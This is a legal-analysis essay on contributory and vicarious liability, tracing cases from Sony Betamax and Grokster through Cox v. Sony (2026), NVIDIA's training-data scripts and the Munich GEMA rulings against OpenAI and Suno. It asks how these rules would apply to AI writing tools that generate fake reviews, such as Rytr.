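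Recording a programme at home to watch later, known as time-shifting, was lawful for two reasons. First, many owners of programmes did not object to it, including the major sports leagues and Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of what was on television, and Stevens did not think they should be able to keep the recorder from people who watched other owners' programmes. Second, even when the owner objected, time-shifting was fair use, an exception that allows some unlicensed copying, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

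Stevens took the rule from patent law, which protects the seller of a "staple article", an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses. Without this protection, a patent owner could control sales of products the patent does not cover. Stevens saw the same danger in the studios' case. The studios had suggested that Sony could pay them a continuing royalty, which would have given them a share of the market for a machine they had not invented.

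Sony knew that some buyers would infringe. But its only contact with them was at the sale, and Stevens found no precedent in copyright law for liability based on such general knowledge. The studios relied on *Kalem*, a 1911 case about a company that filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and advertised the film for public showings. They read it to mean that anyone who supplies the "means" of infringement and encourages its use is liable. Stevens called this a "gross generalization". The film company had supplied the work itself, whereas Sony sold a machine and the studios broadcast the programmes.

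### Advertising to Napster's users

Twenty years later, two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. They followed Napster, a music-sharing service that had kept a central index of its users' files and had shut down when it could not comply with a court order. The two companies had no central index, so they could not see who was copying what.

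Film and music companies sued them. A statistician working for the copyright owners found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted works. The defendants conceded that most downloads infringed, but pointed to lawful uses such as copying Shakespeare or music that bands had released for free. The Ninth Circuit thought these uses were enough to protect the defendants under *Sony*. It read that case as making a supplier of a product with substantial lawful uses liable only if it knew of specific infringements while contributing to them and failed to act.

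The Supreme Court reversed in *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). Justice David Souter explained that *Sony* only prevents courts from presuming a bad intention from a product's design or sale, and does not require them to ignore other evidence of one. A company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement if clear statements or other active steps show that purpose.

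There was plenty of such evidence. StreamCast had designed an advertisement that asked what Napster's users would do to get around a fee or a court-ordered shutdown. Its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because this would put the company in the news. Both companies had helped users who wrote in with questions about playing copyrighted films they had downloaded. Souter drew attention to three features of the companies' conduct:

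- They went after former Napster users, a group already known for wanting free copyrighted music.
- Neither tried to develop a filter or any other way to reduce infringement, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network.
- They made their money from advertisements on users' screens, so they earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was unlawful.

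Souter wrote that a court could not find a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if there was no other evidence of intent and the product had substantial lawful uses. Earning more from heavy use, knowing that customers were infringing, or doing ordinary business such as technical support and updates would not be enough alone either. The decisive evidence was what the companies had written and done to attract infringers. StreamCast's advertising designs counted even if it had not published all of them, since an internal draft can also show what a company intends.

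Souter did not decide whether the software had enough lawful uses to pass the *Sony* test. Six other justices discussed the question and split evenly. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for three, thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal. One film archivist had declared that he welcomed the sharing of his films through Grokster, then testified that he had "no understanding of Grokster". She added that a large number of lawful copies might still be a tiny share of the total. She also criticised the lower courts for not separating the uses of these two products from the uses of file-sharing technology in general.

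Justice Stephen Breyer, also writing for three justices, calculated that around 9% of recordings in the Betamax case were of programmes whose owners had agreed to the recording. About 10% of files on Grokster's network seemed to be lawful, and he expected lawful uses to grow. He valued *Sony* because its clear rule let a company know before launching a product that it would not face ruinous damages for what customers did with it.

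The Rytr commissioners disagreed in much the same way, but they had no comparable figures. Under Ginsburg's approach, Rytr would need evidence that people actually used the review form honestly, and could not rely on the many good uses of AI writing tools in general. Breyer's approach would give more weight to how people could reasonably be expected to use the form in future. The FTC's 2025 order is closer to Breyer's approach, though even he thought that a 10% share of lawful use might not be enough if it would never grow.

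### Knowledge plus material contribution

Most copyright disputes over suppliers never reached the Supreme Court. In those, the federal appeals courts used a test from *Gershwin*, a 1971 Second Circuit case about a company that managed concert artists. The company obtained the titles of the pieces the artists would play and printed the programmes, knowing that they were performing copyrighted music without permission. The court held that someone who knows of the infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is liable. "Materially contributes" was the broadest part of the test because it required no encouragement.

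In a 2007 case against Amazon, the Ninth Circuit adapted the test to the internet. It held that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available through the system, could take simple measures against it, and kept providing access. A company with an ongoing service could therefore start out innocent and become liable after someone told it about a particular infringement.

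Vicarious liability developed separately, from cases about music in public places. Dance halls were liable if an orchestra they hired played copyrighted music without permission, but a landlord who charged a fixed rent and took no part in a tenant's infringement was not liable. In 1963 the Second Circuit treated a chain of stores like a dance hall, holding it liable for pirated records sold by another company that ran its record departments. The chain took 10% or 12% of the receipts and had the power to supervise the departments, and the court wanted to encourage it to use that power.

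The Waltham clock case, decided the same year, has similar facts, though the judge did not use this label. Waltham had the right to approve its licensee's advertising and collected fifty cents per clock. A company that sells access to a writing tool for a flat monthly fee looks more like the landlord, although it can usually close an account faster than a landlord can evict a tenant.

### 163,148 notices

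Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Record companies, including Sony's music business, hired MarkMonitor to find people sharing their music unlawfully. MarkMonitor could trace a file to an internet address, which Cox could match to a subscriber. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

Cox had a thirteen-step system for handling infringement notices. It sent a warning after the second notice for an account, later suspended service until the subscriber responded, and considered ending service after the thirteenth. In the period at issue, it ended service for only 32 subscribers over infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Some employees had written that they were unwilling to act on the notices and preferred to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98%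 of the infringement it identified.

A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 a work. The Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious finding because subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whether they infringed or not, and there was no evidence that customers had joined or paid more because they could infringe. The court upheld the contributory finding because Cox had kept serving customers it knew would infringe. It also threw out the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages, so only the finding of contributory liability still stood when the Supreme Court took the case.

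The Supreme Court ended that liability on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a service provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intention in only two ways:

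- *Inducement.* The provider "actively encourages infringement through specific acts", as Grokster and StreamCast did.
- *A service tailored to infringement.* The service is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it does not make a provider liable. Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, and internet access has many lawful uses, so Cox was not liable for its subscribers' infringement. Thomas did not need to decide whether Cox's warnings were sincere or whether 32 terminations were too few.

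Thomas gave two main reasons for stopping at these two categories. First, the categories match the two forms of secondary liability in the patent statute, which cover actively inducing infringement and knowingly selling a part especially made for it. Second, Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to make one person liable for another's wrong. For this he cited *Central Bank of Denver*, the securities case that Commissioner Swindle had worried about in *Shell*. The Copyright Act has no such provision, so he would not go beyond the forms of liability that the Court had already recognised.

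Thomas also relied on passages about "mere" knowledge from the earlier cases, but they support him less than he suggested. In *Kalem*, the remark about knowledge summarised decisions on sellers of liquor, and the Court added that it did not need to go into such fine points. *Sony* concerned a manufacturer that knew only that some unidentified buyers would infringe. Stevens observed in a footnote that Sony did not supply recorders to "identified individuals known by it to be engaging in continuing infringement". Cox's position was closer to the one described in that footnote, because it had the subscribers' account numbers.

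### Sotomayor's concurrence

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had invented its limit. In *Grokster*, the Court had written that *Sony* did not displace other theories of secondary liability and was never meant to rule out fault-based liability from the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. She considered aiding and abetting one such theory. Thomas did not mention the passage, and Sotomayor's account of what the earlier cases decided is more convincing than his.

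She gave two examples of what an internet provider may now do. It may sell a connection to a company that it knows runs a website made up entirely of pirated material. It may also sell one to a customer who says he needs it because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. The provider has not encouraged infringement in either case, and internet access has lawful uses. The majority did not dispute either example.

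Sotomayor's other objection concerned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gives internet providers a "safe harbour" from liability if they adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Cox could not use the safe harbour because an earlier court decision had found its policy inadequate. She saw the law as a bargain in which providers took reasonable steps against piracy but did not have to respond to every instance. Under the majority's rule, a provider like Cox is safe even if it takes no steps, so it has no reason to take them. Cox's lawyer agreed at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing from then on.

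Thomas answered that the 1998 law creates defences, not liability, and provides that a company's failure to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against it. That is a good reading of the text, but it does not explain why Congress would have offered providers protection from a liability they did not face. The effect is smaller for companies that host other people's files, because they can still face direct or vicarious liability. Ochoa therefore expects them to keep removing infringing material when copyright owners notify them.

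Sotomayor still voted for Cox, because aiding and abetting requires an intention to help the wrong succeed, and she thought the music companies could not prove it. A court can sometimes infer that intention from what the defendant knew. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, a court can treat the giver as having wanted the shooting. But the knowledge has to be specific, as the Supreme Court had recently required in cases about social media companies and gun manufacturers.

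She did not think Cox's knowledge was specific enough. A notice identified only the connection, not who was using it. After three notices about a family home, Cox might be practically certain that someone would use the connection to infringe again, but it would not know which member of the household would do so, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. Some of its customers were smaller internet companies, universities, hospitals and military bases, each with hundreds or thousands of users. Cox had at most been indifferent to what people did with its connections, which did not amount to intending to help them infringe.

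An internet provider whose customer admitted to years of piracy would be in a different position from Cox, because it would know who the customer was and what he wanted. A company that runs a writing model on its own computers is often closer to that position than to Cox's. Cox knew that a file had passed through an address, whereas the model's provider can have the customer's account and the words of the request. Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox would not excuse a provider whose employee had read a customer's plain admission of fraud.

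### Critics and defenders

Lawyers on both sides agree that the decision was a major change. A law firm's note, Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), says it upended decades of lower-court rulings that had allowed liability based on knowledge. Rub, in *The Cox Shock*, writes that Thomas "essentially dismantled" the test of specific knowledge and material contribution, and wonders whether lower courts will apply the opinion as written. On April 6 the Supreme Court vacated a similar ruling against another internet provider, Grande, and told the lower court to reconsider the case.

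Much of the criticism is that Thomas gave little reasoning. His opinion is ten pages long, and four of those cover the facts and history of the case. Ochoa complains that it discusses neither policy nor the lower-court decisions it displaced. He adds that Ginsburg, whose *Grokster* concurrence Thomas cited for his two categories, never wrote that they were the only ones. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) counts hundreds of lower courts that had relied on *Gershwin*, and finds that the ruling leaves as many questions as it answers. But the article also points out that the music companies' account of Cox would fit the electric company, which makes infringement possible too.

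Ochoa's most useful criticism is that Thomas treated a service like a product. Sony sold a video recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, but a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customer. The real dispute was whether the provider must end that relationship once it learns that a particular customer means to infringe. Thomas settled that dispute by quoting cases about products, without discussing it. The difference between a product and a service matters even more for an AI service than for Cox, because an AI service does new work for the customer at every request.

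Other critics focus on Congress. Goldstein (2026), in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*, sides with Sotomayor on the safe harbour. Band (2026), in *Cox v. Sony: Let's Call Gershwin Off*, reports that Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, argued that the Court had ignored decades of precedent and that Congress might need to correct the result.

Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, defends the ruling, arguing that it protects innovation by focusing liability on those most responsible for the harm. The blog post *Observations on Cox v. Sony* supports both this ruling and the Fourth Circuit's on vicarious liability, and concludes that *Grokster* now looks like a narrower exception to *Sony* than people had thought. Ochoa would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, but grants that the rule is clear and should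 be fairly easy to apply. He also thinks that losing internet access, which people can hardly live without, is too harsh a penalty for alleged infringement.

The best defence of the result is that a notice could lead Cox to disconnect a whole family, or a hospital, over one person's downloads. But this does not explain why a provider should be free to connect the self-confessed pirate in Sotomayor's example, and her narrower reasoning would have protected the family just as well. District courts have since begun to apply *Cox* in cases involving NVIDIA and X, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*.

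### Should the copyright rule govern deception?

In his Rytr dissent, Ferguson also relied on *Grokster*, which he presented alongside cases that require knowledge, although Souter wrote in *Grokster* that knowing about infringement would not be enough. The difference hardly mattered in 2024, when appeals courts were still holding suppliers liable for specific knowledge under *Gershwin*, but it does matter after *Cox*.

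Copyright law now recognises two of the three situations in which Ferguson would hold a supplier liable: the product has no real lawful use, or the supplier's purpose is to facilitate the violation. In the third, the supplier knows or has reason to know what a particular customer will do. Thomas rejected this kind of liability three months after the FTC included it in the order withdrawing the Rytr settlement. The table shows how the standards would differ if a court applied them to a writing tool with substantial honest uses.

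| Facts | Ferguson's "reason to know" | The *Cox* majority | Sotomayor's aiding and abetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier advertises the tool for inventing satisfied customers, and buyers use it that way | Liable | Liable, for inducement | Liable |
| One account generates 83,000 reviews and no employee looks | Probably liable if it keeps serving the account | Not liable | Probably not liable |
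| A manufacturer writes that it needs to pose as a customer; an employee reads this and lets the tool write the review, which the manufacturer posts | Liable | Probably not liable, unless writing to order counts as encouragement | Probably liable |

*Cox* does not bind a court in a Section 5 case. Thomas was interpreting secondary liability for copyright infringement, whereas the FTC usually treats supplying the means and instrumentalities of deception as a basis for direct liability. The Ninth Circuit likewise treated the check-printing website's unfair practice as the company's own violation. A defendant would have to persuade a court to adopt the copyright rule by analogy.

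The defendant's best argument would be that Section 5 forbids deceptive practices but doesn't expressly make anyone liable for helping with them, just as the Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for helping infringers. If the Court declined to go beyond its precedents in *Cox* because of that omission, it might also decline to do so under Section 5, where its main precedent on suppliers is *Winsted*. The supplier in that case had written the false label itself, so the FTC could then have less power to hold suppliers liable than copyright owners have.

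A second argument is that liability should be consistent across areas of law. Justice Holmes, in *Kalem*, based liability on "principles recognized in every part of the law", and Ferguson quoted the phrase. It would be odd if an internet provider could knowingly serve a pirate while the maker of a word processor had to investigate a customer who might be writing a fake review. Both have honest customers who would lose out if their supplier became too cautious. Breyer's point about clarity also applies because a small software company can plan around a rule about advertising and lawful uses more easily than one about what it should have noticed.

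Much of the reasoning behind the copyright rule, however, does not apply to consumer protection. Stevens borrowed from patent law because patents and copyrights are both private monopolies, and he did not want their owners to gain control of products they had not created. The FTC has no monopoly to extend and collects no royalties from review generators. It can still ban a useful product, as it did with Rytr's form, so the concern about honest users remains. But the unfairness test already requires the FTC to weigh a practice's benefits. Copyright law has no similar step for a supplier's conduct, so the *Sony* rule is more necessary there.

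The penalties differ too. A wilful infringer can owe up to $150,000 for each work without proof of any actual loss, and Cox faced as much as $1.5 billion. Rytr, by contrast, paid no money in its settlement. With copyright damages that large, a loose standard of knowledge would push companies to disconnect anyone a copyright owner accused.

Copyright owners also have better alternatives to suing a supplier than shoppers do. MarkMonitor could trace a shared song to an address, and record companies do sue individuals. A shopper usually has no such way to trace a fake review. Souter thought the case for suing a supplier was strongest when the law cannot be enforced effectively against everyone who breaks it.

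The cases also differ in who supplied the unlawful content. Sony won partly because it sold a machine and the studios broadcast the programmes. Cox carried files that its customers chose. Rytr's model invented the claims in its drafts, which makes Rytr more like the film company in *Kalem*, which had provided the *Ben-Hur* film and not just a projector. The resemblance is imperfect, because the film company also advertised the unlawful showings, and its film needed no correction before it could be used honestly.

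*Sony* itself is the most awkward authority for applying *Cox* to deception. The case raised the possibility of borrowing from trademark law, which protects buyers from confusion about who made a product. Under the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Inwood*, a manufacturer is liable for trademark infringement if it keeps supplying someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Stevens refused to use that standard in a copyright case because of the "fundamental differences" between the two fields. Those differences also make it hard to see why a copyright rule should govern cases about misleading buyers. The unfair competition cases behind *Winsted* are also much closer to trademark law than to patent law.

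Some parts of the copyright rule therefore fit deception better than others. *Sony*'s protection for products with real lawful uses suits a writing tool, and *Grokster*'s treatment of advertising resembles how the judge treated RemoteSpy, the monitoring software. *Cox*'s refusal to count knowledge of a particular customer's infringement toward liability is much harder to justify for fraud. It rests on a patent statute and on Congress's silence, and it would protect a company that knowingly writes a fake review for a manufacturer.

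Courts may first decide in trademark cases whether to extend the refusal beyond copyright. Ochoa observes that Thomas rejected a standard almost identical to the one in *Inwood*, a case Thomas did not mention. Ochoa predicts that trademark defendants will cite *Cox* against *Inwood* and that appeals courts will disagree. A court could keep *Inwood* because trademark law has a different constitutional basis and purpose, but Ochoa sees no good reason for general principles of secondary liability to differ between trademark and copyright. If courts abandon *Inwood*, the "reason to know" standard will also be harder to defend under Section 5.

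## NVIDIA's download scripts and OpenAI's song lyrics: which product, and whose act

The rule in *Cox* protects a service with substantial lawful uses, as long as its provider does not actively encourage infringement. A judge applying the rule must first decide what "the service" is. That was easy in *Cox*, because an internet connection is a single thing. But a software company can sell hundreds of functions under one name, a few of which may have much narrower uses than the rest.

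The problem came up within six weeks, in a case against NVIDIA. The company, best known for its AI chips, also develops language models and supplies a toolkit, the NeMo Megatron Framework, that customers use to build their own. Three authors had sued it in California for training its models on their books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). They also alleged that the toolkit included scripts, small automated programs, that downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. According to *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, The Pile included a collection of about 196,640 books. The authors said the books came from a pirate site.

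### The toolkit or the scripts

Nine days after *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) asked the court to dismiss the claim that it was liable for its customers' copying. It argued that the product was the whole toolkit, which customers also use to work with licensed text, recognise speech and analyse biological molecules. It said that downloading The Pile was optional and off by default, that the same code worked with any dataset, including customers' own, and that NVIDIA had never promoted the toolkit for piracy. It warned that if downstream misuse were enough for liability, the makers of cloud platforms and data tools would be at risk too.

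This is close to Ferguson's argument about pencils and word processors. Judge Jon Tigar rejected it on May 5, 2026, because he looked at the scripts rather than the toolkit. The authors alleged that the scripts had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement", according to the order as quoted in TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA’s Shadow Library Scripts ‘Have No Other Purpose’ Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026). As the authors described them, the scripts were tailored to infringement, even if the toolkit had other uses. Tigar contrasted them with the video recorder in *Sony* and the internet connection in *Cox*.

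Tigar also accepted the authors' second theory, inducement, and rejected NVIDIA's argument that a supplier induces infringement only by promoting it. He reasoned that advertising is one way to induce infringement, and that writing and distributing code to fetch copyrighted files can be another.

That part of the ruling is easier to attack. In *Grokster*, most of the evidence of encouragement was separate from the software, such as advertising plans and help for users who had downloaded films. If building a function can count as encouraging people to use it, a court could infer a bad intention from design alone, and *Sony* rules out that inference when a product has real lawful uses. Still, a script that fetches one named dataset is much like an instruction, because it specifies what to copy. The nearest equivalent in a writing tool would be a ready-made prompt such as "write as a delighted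 customer who has used this for a month", because the company would have chosen the false part itself.

At this stage, the judge assumes that the authors' allegations are true. NVIDIA argued that the authors had not identified a customer who used its scripts to download The Pile, which could matter a great deal later, when the authors have to prove their claims. The FTC's case against Rytr had a similar gap, because the FTC had no published review produced with Rytr's tool.

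The other concerns what The Pile contains. NVIDIA argued that it had trained one of its own models on parts of The Pile other than the book collection. If those parts were lawful to copy, a customer might have wanted the scripts for them, and "no other purpose" would be too strong. The authors have a good answer if the scripts always downloaded the books too. In a related dispute over disclosure, a magistrate judge ruled that NVIDIA did not have to disclose datasets it downloaded after July 1, 2024, and one of the authors, Abdi Nazemian, appealed, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

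NVIDIA did win on vicarious liability, though the authors may try again. Tigar found they had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from getting or using pirated books, or that access to The Pile drew customers to the toolkit. A hosted writing service would have a harder time arguing that it lacks control over its customers, since it can refuse a request or close an account.

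### A photographer's unanswered notices

Six days after the *Cox* decision, a different federal court in California had already found another ground for not applying it. The photographer Michael Grecco's company alleged that it had sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 notices about his pictures on the site and that Twitter had done nothing. The court let all three of the company's copyright theories go ahead. In a footnote, it distinguished Cox as a company that had at least tried to discourage infringement.

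Frankfurt Kurnit tentatively conclude from this that *Cox* does not protect a company that wilfully ignores specific infringement. That is hard to reconcile with Justice Thomas's opinion, under which a provider is not liable for doing too little about infringement it knows about.

A better reason for treating Twitter differently is that it displayed the photographs on its own site, whereas Cox only carried data between other people's computers. If that is the real distinction, *Grecco* is mostly a case about hosting. It would be of little use in a claim against the supplier of a writing tool, which gives its user a draft but does not display it to the public. The notices also depended on the photographer recognising his own pictures, and a misled shopper has no similar way to trace a review to a tool.

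### How small can the product be?

Whether Rytr sold a general writing tool or a review generator depends on whether the product is the whole service, with its 43 forms, or the single form for reviews. Under Tigar's approach, "review generator" is the better description, because Rytr had built and named that form for reviews.

But that only partly helps the FTC. The scripts in *Nazemian*, as the plaintiffs described them, did something unlawful each time they ran. Whether Rytr's form did something unlawful depended on who was using it and what they did next. The form was built specifically for reviews, but not specifically for fake ones. Even if a court had set aside the other 42 forms, the FTC would still have had to show that few people used this one honestly, and it had no evidence of that.

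An agency could try to avoid that burden by making the product smaller still.

| What counts as the product | Honest uses that remain | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | Most kinds of writing | A supplier can protect a harmful feature by bundling it with useful ones |
| Rytr's 43 forms together | Emails, blog posts, story plots and so on | The same |
| The review form | First drafts for people who have used the product | Someone has to find out how common these are |
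| The review form when the user enters no experience of the product | First drafts that the user corrects | Rytr offered no such form; the category depends on how customers filled it in |
| One draft that a liar posts unchanged | None | The description already contains the violation |

Nearly every tool looks lawful at the top of the table, and any tool looks unlawful at the bottom. Even a pencil has no honest use if it is described as "the pencil, as used to write this forged signature".

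Patent law has dealt with the top of the table, which is relevant because *Cox* took its idea of a tailored service from the patent statute. In *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that a company cannot escape liability by putting a component with no lawful use inside a larger product with other, separable features, because otherwise anyone could evade the rule by bundling. Two years later, in *i4i v. Microsoft*, the same court applied this reasoning to Microsoft Word. It considered Word's editor for custom XML, a kind of code that labels parts of a document, rather than Word as a whole. Microsoft removed the editor and kept selling Word.

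Ferguson had warned that the FTC's theory in Rytr would let it ban Word because someone might write a fake review with it. The patent cases suggest that a court could instead remove one feature and leave the rest of the word processor alone. They give less guidance on which features to remove, because Section 5 has no equivalent of a patent's numbered claims, which define the invention and let a court check whether a feature matches it.

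A workable rule is to stop dividing a product at the smallest part that the supplier built or offered, that it could withdraw without removing the rest, and that can be described without mentioning any customer's bad purpose. A court would then count every use of that part, including honest ones. NVIDIA's scripts qualify because the toolkit would still work without them. Rytr's review form also qualifies, because the company withdrew it and kept its other 42 forms. The category "requests from people who intend to lie" does not qualify, because the supplier never built or offered it separately.

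This test is preferable mainly because it follows the purpose of the *Sony* rule. The Court protected the Betamax because an order against it would have taken the machine from people who were doing nothing wrong. If a supplier can remove one feature without affecting the rest of the product, honest uses of the rest do not justify keeping that feature. Honest uses of the feature itself still count in favor of keeping it, and defining the feature to exclude them would defeat the protection altogether. The test also has some support in the punchboard cases, where Gellman Brothers' general merchandise business did not protect its two catalogue pages of boards.

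The strongest objection is that suppliers could avoid the test by not labelling anything. A company could delete its review form, tell no one, and let the same customers type the same words into a blank chat window. It would benefit somewhat from doing so, and perhaps it should, because a blank window does not invite anyone to request a testimonial from two keywords, and closing it would take something useful away from every other user.

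The test is also less precise for a general-purpose model than for Rytr. No part of the model's weights contains only review-writing, so a provider cannot remove that ability as Rytr removed a form. It can train the model to handle review requests in a particular way, such as by asking for facts or refusing. But if each trained behaviour counted as a part of the product, there would be as many parts as things people ask for. It seems better to apply the test to the model as a whole unless the provider has built or promoted something narrower, such as a template, a customised assistant or an advertised "testimonial mode". What the provider should do about a single suspicious request then depends on what it knew about the customer, not on what the model is for.

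### Lyrics in answer to a one-line question

*Nazemian* is about material that goes into a model. So is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a June 2026 ruling that let film companies proceed against Meta for allegedly downloading their films as training data. Model outputs raise a different difficulty. In December 2025, Sookman (2025) analysed a ruling on contributory infringement and model outputs in Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI, but the judge wrote that ruling three months before *Cox*.

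*Cox* limits liability for other people's infringement. A copyright owner who objects to a model's output therefore has good reason to argue that the provider made the copy itself, because the model's many lawful uses would then be no defence. GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, had already won with that argument in Munich's regional court in November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

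The case concerned nine well-known German songs. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the chorus or asked questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" ChatGPT ran no web search, so the text came from the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The answers mixed memorized lyrics with invented ones. ChatGPT gave all 25 words of the chorus of "36 Grad" correctly but invented the first verse when asked for it next.

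According to DW, OpenAI argued that the chatbot produces text only in response to prompts, so any responsibility for it lay with users. The court disagreed, saying in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025) that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this". To decide who had done the copying, it applied *Tatherrschaft*, a concept from German criminal law meaning control over the act. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and the models had determined the specific words. The users had set off the copying by asking a short, open question that supplied none of the lyrics, but this did not make them the ones who copied.

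LG München I found that OpenAI was responsible for the content of its models, unlike two kinds of supplier that German law treats more leniently. One is the company behind an internet radio recorder, which only provides the equipment, much as Sony did, while the user makes the recording. The court wrote that "the models are not recording devices" (translated from German). The other is the operator of a sales platform, who is not responsible for what sellers write in their listings.

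OpenAI also asked for the kind of allowance courts had made for search engines and platforms, because people can use its model for anything, but the judges refused. The extra conditions in those cases, such as a central role and deliberate action, exist to decide when someone who is only indirectly involved should be liable. A company that commits the act itself cannot use them as a defence. OpenAI would have met the conditions for liability anyway, since it had known since 2021 that its models could memorise training text.

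The court left one way for responsibility to pass to users, who might take over control of the act by provoking an output. It did not have to decide how much provocation that would take. GEMA's own tests were not completely neutral, because some used customised assistants with instructions describing an expert who could reproduce all song lyrics correctly and in full. But those instructions did not contain a line of any song.

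In July 2026 the same court went further in a case against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed in the complete original lyrics with the song's title and a musical style. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht" they entered the same prompt 176 times. LG München I (2026) still held Suno liable for the resulting recordings. The infringing tune had come from the model, and in its discussion of US fair use the court stressed that the prompts had given the lyrics but no musical instructions.

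An appeal in the OpenAI case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the official publication of the judgment lists no date for a decision on it. American judges might instead find that the user made the copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that when a cable company stored customers' recordings on its own servers, the customer who pressed the button made the copy. But that system recorded whichever programme the customer selected and did not write anything new.

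### Who wrote the line about shedding?

Holyoak argued that any misrepresentation in a review drafted with Rytr was the user's, because the user made the choices behind it. The Munich court's reasoning is a good test of this argument because it distinguishes the person who starts the process from whoever determines the words.

Holyoak's view is unconvincing as an account of who composed the text. Someone who asks for the lyrics of a named song at least wants a particular text, but Rytr's user typed "this product" and "dog shampoo" and got a review saying that the dog shed less. On the Munich court's approach, the user triggered that sentence but did not determine its content. The company that trained the model and the company that built the form had far more influence on it. How to divide responsibility between those two companies is a separate question, which did not arise in Munich because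 OpenAI filled both roles.

It is much better as an account of who deceived the public. Copyright law can treat a lyric as copied once the words appear on the user's screen and in the chat history. But a false sentence about shedding deceives no one until somebody presents it to buyers as true, and only the user does that. The user can also check the sentence against a real dog, whereas checking a protected lyric doesn't make copying it lawful.

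In ordinary writing, the person who composes a sentence usually also vouches for it. With a text generator, the system composes the sentence and the user vouches for it. GEMA's victory supports holding the provider responsible for the composing. Whether that is enough under Section 5 depends on the old dispute over the means and instrumentalities doctrine. If the supplier must have made a false claim to the public, as Swindle thought in the *Shell* case, composing a draft would not be enough. If supplying the means is sufficient, the fact that those means included the false words counts heavily against the provider.

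GEMA also brought a claim closer to deception, seeking to stop OpenAI from crediting songwriters with garbled versions of their lyrics. The court rejected it because the garbled texts were still adaptations of the songwriters' own work, and because such an error affected only their professional lives, and not seriously enough to support the claim. The court did not blame the user for the false attribution.

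The exception for provoked outputs leads to an odd result when applied to fraud. Suppose the shampoo's manufacturer writes out every lie in detail, explains that the text has to sound like a customer, and asks the model to polish the grammar. The provider is less responsible for the words than in the two-keyword case, because the manufacturer determined the content. But the provider also knows, or could know, exactly what is going on, which a vague request wouldn't reveal. A rule based only on authorship would therefore treat the provider more leniently in the case where it has more knowledge of the fraud, or more opportunity to learn of it.

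### Section 230 and generated text

US courts have had to decide a similar question since 1996 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the main legal protection for companies that publish what other people write online. A court may not treat such a company as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The Act defines a content provider broadly, as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

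Section 230 usually protects a shopping site that displays a false shampoo review, because a customer wrote it. The company whose model drafted the review may not be protected, because the statute covers only information provided by "another" party. If the company is even partly responsible for creating the sentence about shedding, that sentence is also its own content, and Section 230 does not cover it. If the words are entirely the user's, as Holyoak's reasoning would suggest, the company may be protected. Authorship, which decided the Munich case, would probably decide this one too. Section 230 would not have helped OpenAI against GEMA even in the United States, because it does not limit intellectual property law.

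The leading case on partial responsibility is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. A website for finding flatmates required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to say what they wanted in a flatmate. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory answers. The site kept its protection for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked. The judges considered each feature separately, as Tigar later did with NVIDIA's toolkit, and asked whether the company had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

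The opinion gives an example that applies well to writing tools. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's defamatory message keeps the protection, but one who removes the word "not" from a statement that someone did not steal a work of art loses it, because the edit created the falsehood. Fixing the grammar in an owner's review is like correcting the spelling, while adding a claim about a shinier coat that the owner never mentioned is much more like removing the "not".

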